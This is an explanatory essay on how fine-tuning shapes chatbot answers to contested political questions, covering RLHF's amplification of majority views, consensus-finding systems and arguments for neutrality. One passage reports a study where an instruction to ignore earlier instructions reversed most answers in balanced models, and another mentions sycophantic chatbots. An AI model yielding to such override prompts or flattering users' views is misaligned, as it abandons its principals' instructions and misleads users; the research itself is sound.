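# What chatbot fine-tuning should aim at when people disagree: consensus, neutrality or the representation of diverse perspectives

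## How fine-tuning shapes what a chatbot says on contested questions

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next word. After initial training on a large part of the internet, the model can continue an argument for or against almost anything. Fine-tuning, the training that follows, turns it into a chatbot that answers questions in a consistent way. It also determines much of what the chatbot says when a user asks a contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal or whether taxes are too high. Informed people disagree about these questions because of their values as well as the facts.

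Developers and researchers have proposed several goals for a chatbot's answers to contested questions. The chatbot could state what the sides (groups of people who give the same answer) have in common, favour none of them, set out the range of views, or deliberately give weight to people whom public debate tends to leave out. Unless developers adjust it, the standard method of fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever most of its raters prefer, rather than towards any of these goals.

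### From predicting text to answering questions

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) illustrates general training with the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". By learning to fill such gaps in billions of sentences, a model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it also picks up the biases in those sentences. Before fine-tuning, what it says about immigration depends largely on how the prompt begins.

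In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people or another language model write good answers to sample requests, and training makes those answers more probable. This also shapes the values a model expresses, even when nobody intends it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) compared WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, with Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks. Both are popular collections whose makers mainly wanted a model that follows instructions. On topics such as immigration and abortion, 72.3% of the sampled WildChat items took a neutral stance, while 67% of the Alpaca items supported the policy or cause in question. After training on WildChat, a small model from Llama, Meta's openly available family, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally on immigration, and most of that shift came in the first tenth of the training. The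 same model trained on Alpaca became 15 points more likely to support immigration.

Then come the raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which ties the scores r of two answers to the share of people who prefer A:

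P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the score alone would lead the chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training therefore maximises the expected reward minus a weight, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the original model's. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model and in theory reaches the same result.

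Developers use written rules of behaviour throughout fine-tuning. In 2023 OpenAI gave its reviewers guidelines that included "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" and an instruction not to favour any political group. Under Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model does some of the rating that humans would otherwise do, judging answers against a written list of principles. People still influence the result even with such rules. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that annotators supply the "human preferences" in the data, while project managers and clients often choose which values take priority. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that raters' social and political backgrounds shape the result, and that a homogeneous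 group of raters produces a model that fits that group's expectations.

### What becomes of a 60 to 40 split

Better recruitment of raters looks like the obvious remedy. The arithmetic of RLHF shows why it is not enough.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption the reward model puts A ahead by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. Suppose also that the original model gives the two answers equally often and that β is 0.1. Write q for the probability that the tuned model gives A. Training looks for the q that maximises

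q·r(A) + (1 − q)·r(B) − β·[q·ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.5)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives r(A) − r(B) = β·ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the tuned model gives answer A. With a reward difference of 0.405 and β = 0.1, the odds of A are e^(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1, so the tuned model gives answer A 98% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result that both RLHF and DPO raise the raters' odds to the power 1/β and multiply them by the original model's odds. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the tuned model gives A when both answers start out equally likely.

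| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The reward model preserves the minority view. Its gap of 0.405 represents the 60 to 40 split, which the reinforcement step then exaggerates. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Even a flawless sample of a country divided 60 to 40 would therefore produce a chatbot whose answers split 98 to 2.

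Researchers give two accounts of the penalty's effect on variety, which seem to conflict but are both right. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the penalty as a way to keep some of the original model's variety, since the reward itself ignores variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for the loss of variety. With no penalty, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it. With β at 0.1, the minority answer keeps some probability, but far less than its share of support. Raising β to 1 would restore proportion in this example, but it would also hold the model close to its original behaviour in every other respect. The original model's habits also carry over. If it had given answer B nine times in ten, the tuned model would give A about 86% of the time instead of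 98%.

Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that ties the model to its starting point, so a developer can adjust each separately. In theory, one setting makes the model's answers match the raters' proportions exactly, but the quality of the text suffered before they reached it. They got the best results with settings between that one and the standard method.

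The 98% figure assumes that there are only two answers, A and B, which start out equally likely and take different views. It also assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model has learned the split exactly, and that the chatbot can assign any probabilities to the answers and is trained until it reaches the optimum. Real training often stops earlier, which Xiao and colleagues think reduces the distortion without removing it, because the target itself is skewed. In much real training data, the two answers also barely differ in the view they take.

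### Disagreement over facts and disagreement over values

Developers should sometimes want fine-tuning to exaggerate the majority view. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used set of ratings, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. When raters misread an answer or click carelessly, exaggerating the majority corrects their mistakes, as a majority vote would. If only 60% of raters recognised the correct immigration rate, a chatbot should still give that rate more than 60% of the time.

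Bhatia and colleagues distinguish factual questions, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from questions about what ought to happen, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" On the second question, a 40% minority reflects a difference in judgement rather than measurement error.

Most policy questions mix facts and values. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs the increase would eliminate, which is a factual question, though it may be hard to answer. It also depends on whether higher pay for many workers justifies the loss of some jobs. That is a question of values, so two people who accept the same employment forecast can still vote differently.

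González Barman and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw this line sharply. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they argue that factual judgements also involve values, because anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence has to decide which error would be worse. An economist who says that a wage rise eliminates few jobs has decided how much evidence is enough, and that decision depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. The objection means that questions can't be sorted cleanly into two kinds, but it doesn't make the immigration rate a matter of taste. Questions still differ in how much their answers depend on values, and that difference is enough to show where sharpening helps and where it removes one side's view.

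Ordinary preference training cannot make even that rough distinction. One rater may reject answer B because it contains a wrong figure, and another because it favours higher wages, but both choices are recorded as a preference for A over B. The reward model turns both into the same kind of score.

### Whose opinions the models expressed

The best-known early measurement of fine-tuning's effect on the opinions models express is now dated. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models with only general training came closest to moderate and lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's fine-tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated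 and wealthier ones.

The match with liberals fell from 0.774 for davinci, an OpenAI model without fine-tuning, to 0.721 for text-davinci-003, a later one trained by RLHF. The match with very conservative respondents fell from 0.772 to 0.661. The tuned model had thus moved away from both groups, and about twice as far from the very conservative. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model tends to place more than 99% of the probability on a single option, while real groups, liberals included, are divided. The 60 to 40 arithmetic would predict this pattern, but OpenAI had not published enough about its raters or its training to prove the connection. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the same groups as the company's untuned models. The study covered only the United States and only multiple-choice answers, so it does not show whether such leanings carry over to ordinary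 conversation, which the later tests of political lean examine.

Later work attributes much of a chatbot's stance on contested questions to the sample answers it is trained on rather than to the raters. Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models through each stage of training and found that supervised fine-tuning set most of the stances. Preference training on two popular sets of ratings mostly altered them little, although two of the three preference methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. The paired answers in those sets differed mainly in length, tone and style, so raters had no opposing views to choose between. The researchers then built pairs that did take opposite stances. When the pairs favoured the same view as supervised fine-tuning, DPO strongly amplified it, but when they favoured the opposite view, DPO moved the model only part of the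 way towards it. Proximal policy optimisation, the classic reinforcement method, hardly moved the model.

The most direct test so far controls the mixture of opinions in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which the most common Democratic answer differs from the most common Republican one, and built eleven training sets in which the Democratic share ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They did the same for education and religion, then trained three openly available models on these sets using five combinations of methods. On questions that the training had covered, every combination exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For party, the average excess was about 12 points, roughly half of what it would have been if the models had always given the larger side's answer. Supervised fine-tuning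 exaggerated the imbalance without any reward or drift penalty, so the formula above cannot be the whole explanation. On questions that the training had not covered, the models leaned the same way but generally did not exaggerate the imbalance.

Two of their findings are relevant to correcting a lean. Letting the model reason before it answered brought its answers close to the proportions in the training set. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set removed an existing preference, whereas DPO on the same set left most of it in place. But balanced models were easier to sway with a prompt. Among models trained in two stages, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer reversed 58% of the targeted answers in models balanced throughout, compared with 2% in models with a consistent Republican lean and 14% in those with a consistent Democratic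 lean.

### Four goals for the same question

Developers who don't want a chatbot to exaggerate the majority view have to choose a different target and train for it. The proposed targets would lead to quite different answers on, for example, the minimum wage.

A chatbot trained to state common ground would answer a question about raising the minimum wage with a single statement that supporters and opponents can both endorse, perhaps that full-time work should cover basic living costs and that small firms need time to adjust. To find such statements, developers collect individual approval scores from each side and combine them into one score for the group, using a formula called a social welfare function.

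Neutrality means not favouring one side. A neutral chatbot would report the evidence on pay and employment, decline to recommend a vote, and treat users who oppose the rise the same as those who support it.

Presenting the range of views means giving the reasons people offer for a large rise, a small rise and no rise at all. Advocates of this approach distinguish three kinds of pluralism, in which the views appear together in one answer, on request, or in proportion across many answers.

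The fourth goal is to give deliberate weight to marginalised viewpoints, meaning those of people whose social position gives them little say in public debate or in how training data is made. In a debate about the minimum wage, these people might be migrant kitchen workers whose employers already ignore the legal rate. González Barman and colleagues argue that people in such positions can notice flaws in a prevailing account that more advantaged people miss.

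## The case for training a model to state common ground

The case for common ground starts from the fact that people who disagree often have to live with the same decision. A country that argues about its minimum wage still ends up with one figure, which applies to supporters and opponents of a rise alike. People who disagree about a treaty or a school's phone rule must likewise share one text. A society gains from having many viewpoints, as Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) grant in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, but its members cannot act together without some agreement.

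People can agree on a statement more easily than they can change their minds. An employer and a union member can endorse the same statement about the minimum wage and still disagree about the figure. But finding such a statement by hand is slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates spent 20 years in repeated consultation to produce a formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. Citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public meets to discuss policy, are expensive to run and can include only a limited number of people.

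Training a model to state common ground could also help the minority in the 60 to 40 split. Ordinary preference training produces answers that nearly all reflect the view of the 60%, but this model would have to write something the 40% would also endorse. Researchers can check whether it has succeeded by asking the people concerned whether they endorse the statement. Google DeepMind has built two systems and tested them this way.

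### Sixteen drafts and a predicted vote

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 152 questions about British policy, had Chinchilla generate thousands more in the same style, and removed any that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory replies, which left 2,922. In total, 3,211 people in the United Kingdom took part, in 746 groups.

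Each member of a group of four or five types a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The model receives the question and the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. For each member and each draft, a reward model uses the question and the member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with the draft. A social welfare function combines the predictions for each draft into one group score. The members then rate the highest-scoring draft from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality.

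The main departure from standard fine-tuning is the reward model, which scores an answer separately for each person, whereas an ordinary reward model gives it the same score whoever is asking. The selection step can therefore consider who dislikes a draft and how much. Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate six statements, turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons (up to 15 per person, leaving out ties), and trained the model to predict which of two statements someone with a given opinion would prefer.

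They trained the drafting model separately, on statements that participants had rated 6 or higher for quality on average. They did not filter these statements for agreement, since they wanted drafts that took a variety of stances and used the scoring to find the one a particular group would accept. They ran the cycle of drafting, rating and retraining twice.

### The average member or the unhappiest one

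How should the five predictions become one score? Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted approvals of the n members, and α, which is zero or more, sets how heavily inequality between them counts. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average, the utilitarian choice. As α grows, low scores weigh more, until at infinity only the lowest score matters. This limit is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement best for the worst-off member. At α = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean (the n-th root of the product of the scores) replaces the formula.

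The choice can change which statement wins. For example, four members of a five-person group might love statement A and the fifth hate it, while all five find statement B acceptable.

| Statement | Approval of the five members | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Statement A wins at the utilitarian end of the scale and at α = 1, but somewhere before α = 2 the fifth member's objection begins to outweigh the others' enthusiasm. Much of political philosophy is about how much weight such an objection should get.

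Bakker and colleagues compared formulas that select a statement by the average, the product or the lowest of its scores, and found that neither the average rating nor the lowest rating in the group changed reliably with the formula. They point out that selecting by the plain average had already raised the lowest ratings. Another plausible reason is that 16 drafts by a model trained to write agreeable group statements rarely include anything like statement A. The choice of formula may still matter, because the groups were small and in about half the rounds all the members started out on the same side. A larger and angrier group might well lead to drafts that the formulas rank differently.

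### Did people agree with the statements?

Participants preferred the trained system's statements to those of Chinchilla without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time, whether or not Chinchilla's prompt included examples. The system's advantage was smaller but still statistically significant in a fairer comparison, against the same fine-tuned model without the scoring step. In 41% of the rounds where group members had started on different sides, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. The results were about as good for questions on topics not covered in training.

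They also compared the statements with opinions that other members of the group had written. Participants preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite human opinion 65% of the time. The comparison favoured the machine statements, since the humans were arguing their own case and nobody had asked them to find agreement.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the model's statements reflected the views of the particular group or were just pleasant paragraphs that anyone would accept. They silently left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input, then asked everyone to rate the result. The excluded members agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did. So the statements did respond to the particular people in the group, though a gap of under half a point suggests that much of their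 appeal was general.

An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the divisive rounds shows how a consensus statement can treat a dissenter's view. Asked about speed limits, one participant wanted them lower, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths. Another thought they were mainly fine. The third wanted to keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones in built-up areas. The model's statement opened with the claim that "speed limits are currently appropriate", then called for stricter enforcement near schools and for educating people about the effects of driving fast on fuel use and pollution. The first participant's reasons appear in the statement, but they support an information campaign instead of lower limits.

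### The Habermas Machine

The second system addresses this problem by letting people respond. Tessler and colleagues named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party in private, so participants never talk to one another. The experiments, again in the United Kingdom, involved 5,734 people.

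As before, group members, usually five, each write an opinion, and a fine-tuned Chinchilla drafts 16 statements. But the reward model's predictions are now used only to rank the drafts for each member, and an election replaces the welfare formula. Tessler, Evans and colleagues switched to rankings, which record only the order of a person's preferences, because averaging scores rewards anyone who exaggerates and relies on the doubtful assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

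The election uses a method devised by Markus Schulze, which compares the statements two at a time and counts how many voters prefer each. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that connect them. Tessler and colleagues chose it because near-copies of a statement can't split its vote, a property called independence of clones.

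The Habermas Machine holds this election in two stages. It first simulates the election, using the predicted rankings as ballots, and repeats the simulation on fresh batches of drafts to get several winners. The real members then rank those winners, and the same method picks one. In the critique round that follows, each member privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement, the machine drafts revisions based on the opinions and critiques, and the group votes again. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

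Participants chose the revised statement over the first winning statement 64 to 68% of the time, depending on the sample. They may have preferred it only to justify the effort they had put in, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which people wrote critiques and then ranked statements that the machine had drafted with or without access to those critiques. Participants still gave higher rankings to the statements drafted with the critiques.

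To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Part of this advantage came from length, since the machine wrote about 126 words to the mediator's 105, but participants endorsed its statements more strongly even after the analysis controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, and neither they nor the machine had a critique round. A professional with more time might do much better. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority view, but saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

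The drafting and reward models date from 2022 and are small by today's standards. Tessler and colleagues did find that theirs outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was prompted but not fine-tuned for the task. That comparison is also dated, since several generations of models have followed.

### Who moved, and towards whom

People disagreed less after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points. When one person moves from the minority to the majority in a group of five, the score rises by 40 points, so the gain equals roughly one such move for every five discussions. In the first sample, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only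 read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so the statements had an effect that exposure to other views alone did not. Groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the effect came from mediation itself rather than anything particular to the machine.

The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. Someone who cares about minority views will want to know whether the statements pushed people toward the majority.

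Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions. They turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and used it to place the text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then worked out what mixture of the members' opinions best reproduced the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than their share of the group. The measure is coarse, because a text's place on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own position. Still, the rise is consistent with dissenters using their critiques to move the text back towards their own views.

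The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. Its groups all discussed the same nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. On some questions, the groups moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51%, and support for cutting the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75%. Views on Brexit did not shift. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57%, so the liberal leanings that fine-tuned models have shown elsewhere may not explain the changes. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far the statements leaned one way and how many people moved that way, but with little more than a hundred group discussions, they could have missed a modest effect.

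### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

These figures are averages over many groups. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing in the voting method protects the minority in any particular group. Schulze's method is majoritarian, so a statement that 51% of the group rank first wins, whatever the other 49% think of it.

They imagine a model that produces 99 neutral summaries of a discussion and one statement that insults a minority. The voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable. If 51% of voters slightly prefer the insult, it beats every neutral summary by 51 to 49 and becomes the group's "common ground". Independence of clones, which was a reason to choose the method, is part of the problem because it makes 99 neutral summaries count for no more than one.

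Chooi and colleagues propose a different test, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Every group can block some statements, and larger groups can block more. A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer roughly 70% or more of the alternatives to it. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

The original version assumed a fixed list of options. A language model can produce an endless supply, so Chooi and colleagues measure the alternatives by how often the model would write them. A group T out of n voters blocks a statement a if there is some set of statements S that every member of T prefers to a, and

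probability of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where ε is a tolerance. A larger ε makes blocking harder. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement, its critical ε, serves as a score for how well the statement represents common ground, with zero the best.

With ε at zero, the insulting statement now fails. The insulted minority of 2% can block it if they prefer alternatives that make up more than 98% of what the model writes, and they prefer all 99 neutral summaries, which make up 99%. The 51% who preferred the insult can't block a neutral summary, because they would need preferred alternatives that make up more than 49%, and the insult makes up only 1%.

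A simple procedure can find a statement in the core. It draws many statements from the model, picks a voter at random and removes the remaining statement that voter likes least, then repeats this with another voter until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the last statement is very probably in the core, within the tolerance ε, if the initial draw is large enough. The number of statements required grows roughly with 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the size of the population. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other method can succeed with substantially fewer statements or fewer questions to voters.

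For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, however, the formula for the guarantee requires about 10,800 statements, compared with the 16 that the Habermas Machine chooses from. It also requires almost as many judgements by voters, each of whom would have to look through a very long list. Voters can compare two statements at a time instead, which is easier for them but takes many more questions.

Simulations suggest that far less is usually enough. Chooi and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, play 100 American voters with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements as each voter would. The selection methods used only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto method of the kind just described chose statements with an average critical ε of 0.0008, where lower is better. Schulze's method scored 0.0108, and picking the statement with the most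 first places scored 0.0865, which is worse than a random choice. The methods ranked in the same order on the other topics. Schulze's score was still close to zero, so the majoritarian danger was possible but not regular in these simulations. The results may not hold for real voters, since a language model played all of the voters.

The core has two limits that matter for fine-tuning. First, a group's power to block a statement depends on what the model tends to write. If the model in the example had written insults 60% of the time, a 10% minority would have needed to prefer more than 90% of the model's statements to an insult in order to block it, and could have counted on only 40%. Second, Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must itself be broadly acceptable to the voters, so the outcome still depends on the developer's training choices, which the voting was supposed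 to constrain.

The other limit is that the core doesn't exclude platitudes. If two equal sides each rank their own half of the statements first and a vague remark about the importance of the issue next, neither can block the remark, because neither prefers more than half of the alternatives to it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues have a similar worry about the Habermas Machine, that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce short, bland statements with little content. They suggest working upwards from small groups, though nobody has shown that the final statement would still have substance. For example, 1,000 residents could start at 100 tables of ten, then combine into clusters of ten tables, and finally into one group.

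### Should deliberation aim at agreement at all?

All of this assumes that agreement is worth having. In a 1999 article, the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe gave the best-known argument against organising democracy around it. In her view, conflict is a permanent part of politics, and every consensus leaves somebody out. Democracy can, however, turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She called this agonistic pluralism, from the Greek word for a contest. An agonist would see the speed-limit statement as a small defeat that its author has presented as an agreement.

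Other critics of the Habermas Machine have reached related conclusions for different reasons. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025) questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it can include every moral outlook. According to the summary in Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe also argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be designed to end in consensus; he saw consensus as a precondition of the sort of discourse that ought to guide deliberation. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) objects that the design narrows the political and gives humans a secondary role. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the website of the computing magazine CACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods, each making policy with the machine and never meeting.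 He doubts that this should be called deliberation, and notes that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust the people they disagreed with.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who designed the machine, replied in 2026 that common ground is whatever people are prepared to accept for the purposes of a conversation, not necessarily a shared conviction. It can include a statement of the form "we agree on X and disagree on Y". They cite Mouffe herself in support of making legitimate differences visible. They add that the machine's output is a non-binding proposal, which people can criticise, revise or reject. They largely concede that the method lacks human contact, but say that because it can include thousands of people, it also helps those who would otherwise have no say.

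This is a good reply as far as the text of a statement goes, since a group that knows exactly where it disagrees is better placed to vote than one that has been persuaded to agree. But the training does not require a statement to name disagreements. The machine picks whatever the members will probably rank highly, so a paragraph that names an unresolved conflict is chosen only if it is likely to rank above one that glosses over it. Zaghouani proposes requiring every draft to include a line on the remaining tensions and at least one minority criticism, and allowing participants to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. This proposal has not been tested in an experiment.

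An agonist would not be satisfied even then, because somebody still decides how to describe the disagreement. In politics, the description often has a large effect on who wins. A dispute about asylum, for example, can be described as being about "border control" or about "protection". The Habermas Machine's best protection against this objection is its critique round, which lets participants contest the wording.

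### From five known people to one stranger

The statements in these experiments got most of their quality, and nearly all of their legitimacy, from a group of people who wrote opinions for a reward model to work from, gave critiques and voted. A chatbot has none of this when one person asks it whether abortion should be legal.

A developer could collect opinions from a panel, train the chatbot on the statements that the panel endorsed, and give those statements to every user. The panel's approval would then substitute for the user's. Whether that works depends on who sits on the panel, as it does for any scheme of public input into a model's rules. In the test with silently omitted opinions, people agreed less with a statement when the model had not received their view, and a chatbot's user is always in that position. The drop in agreement was modest among British participants recruited from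 the same online platform, but it could be much larger for a user in Nairobi or rural Texas.

Chooi and colleagues simulated something close to a chatbot's situation. They asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement, first knowing only the topic, then with increasing amounts of information. It did well for a mixed population. They then repeated the exercise with an electorate of conservatives. The table shows the average critical ε on abortion, where lower is better.

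| How the statement came about | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto method, choosing among 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model given the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model given the statements and the voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice among all 100 statements | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

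When the model was given only the topic, its statements did worse overall for conservatives than statements drawn at random. They did worst on abortion and were also worse than chance on the environment, but they beat chance on the other four topics. The conservatives were simulated, and a language model may exaggerate what conservatives think. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about a model's unaided guesses at common ground. Those guesses seem to fit a general audience but may fail a particular one, and a chatbot answering a stranger cannot determine which audience it has.

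The developer could also score answers by side instead of by person, and look for the one that supporters and opponents approve of about equally. This is the idea behind maximum equal approval, which is a test of neutrality. It needs no information about the individual user, but someone has to define the sides beforehand.

A statement of common ground may also be factually wrong. Bakker and colleagues did not train their system for accuracy, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine doesn't check what people tell it, so an ill-informed group may get an ill-informed statement. In a citizens' assembly, expert witnesses can correct such errors, but a chatbot's user has often come for the information in the first place. If most of the panel overestimated immigration, a statement tuned to the panel's approval might repeat the mistake. The statement could also misrepresent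 how far people agree. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present a consensus statement as a unanimous view, and a chatbot does roughly this when it tells a user that "most people can agree that…". Machine summaries also tend to under-represent minority views, which would make that claim less accurate.

The deeper problem is that the argument for this goal applies to groups, which need common ground because they have to act together. A person asking a chatbot about abortion usually doesn't have to act with anyone. She may be making up her mind or trying to understand her sister. A statement like the speed-limit one would be a poor answer for her because it would give the position three people had settled on and leave out the best argument one of them had made.

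Some users, however, do have a group. A parent drafting a phone policy for a divided school board can paste in emails from both sides, ask for wording that each could accept, and return with the board's objections to the draft. This is close to what the Habermas Machine does, so the evidence from it applies fairly directly. The case for training a chatbot to state common ground is strong when it helps people who must decide something together. The case is weaker for making this the default answer to a stranger's question about abortion, because the chatbot would be claiming an agreement that the stranger was never asked to join.

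## The case for neutrality, and the argument that it is impossible

When a user asks whether abortion should be legal, a neutral chatbot can explain the dispute, supply the relevant facts and leave the conclusion to her. It does not have to claim that people agree. Critics reply that nobody can describe a political dispute without taking some part in it.

### Why a chatbot should stay out of the argument

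A newspaper columnist who argues for a higher minimum wage does not wrong her readers, because they know she has opinions and can easily read her opponents. A chatbot's lean is harder to notice. It may write three detailed paragraphs when asked to argue for one side and a few bullet points when asked to argue for the other, and a user who sees only one of those answers has nothing to compare it with. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's maker Anthropic, argues that a model fails to respect users' independence, and fails to help them form their own judgement, if it makes a more persuasive case for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments.

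Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, warns that if Claude nudged its many users towards one view, it could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It recommends imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the response that suits them all. A thousand people asking about abortion would include many on each side, so arguing for one side would serve some of them badly.

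A second argument for neutrality is that it is hard to know which view is best, and reasonable people disagree. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept this as a good reason to want neutrality, although they argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that it cannot be fully achieved. Better models will not remove the difficulty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but does not determine how to trade one value against another. A developer who trained a chatbot to support a higher minimum wage would have to be right about values as well as jobs, and AI companies have no special expertise in values. Citizens also lack that expertise but have to take a side when they vote, whereas a chatbot does not have to take one.

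Neutrality about values could also protect a chatbot's credibility on facts. Newspapers, universities and government offices often try to stay neutral because people of all opinions rely on them, and a chatbot that answers questions about tax law, medicine and immigration is in a similar position. If conservatives conclude that it leans liberal, they may stop believing its immigration figures as well as its opinions.

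Users may not reward neutrality. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, and note that some will see a neutral answer as censorship. A company that cared only about satisfying users would build a sycophantic chatbot that agreed with each of them. But if everyone has to share one chatbot, a neutral one may be many people's second choice, because they would like one that favours their opponents even less.

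### Intent, effect and degree

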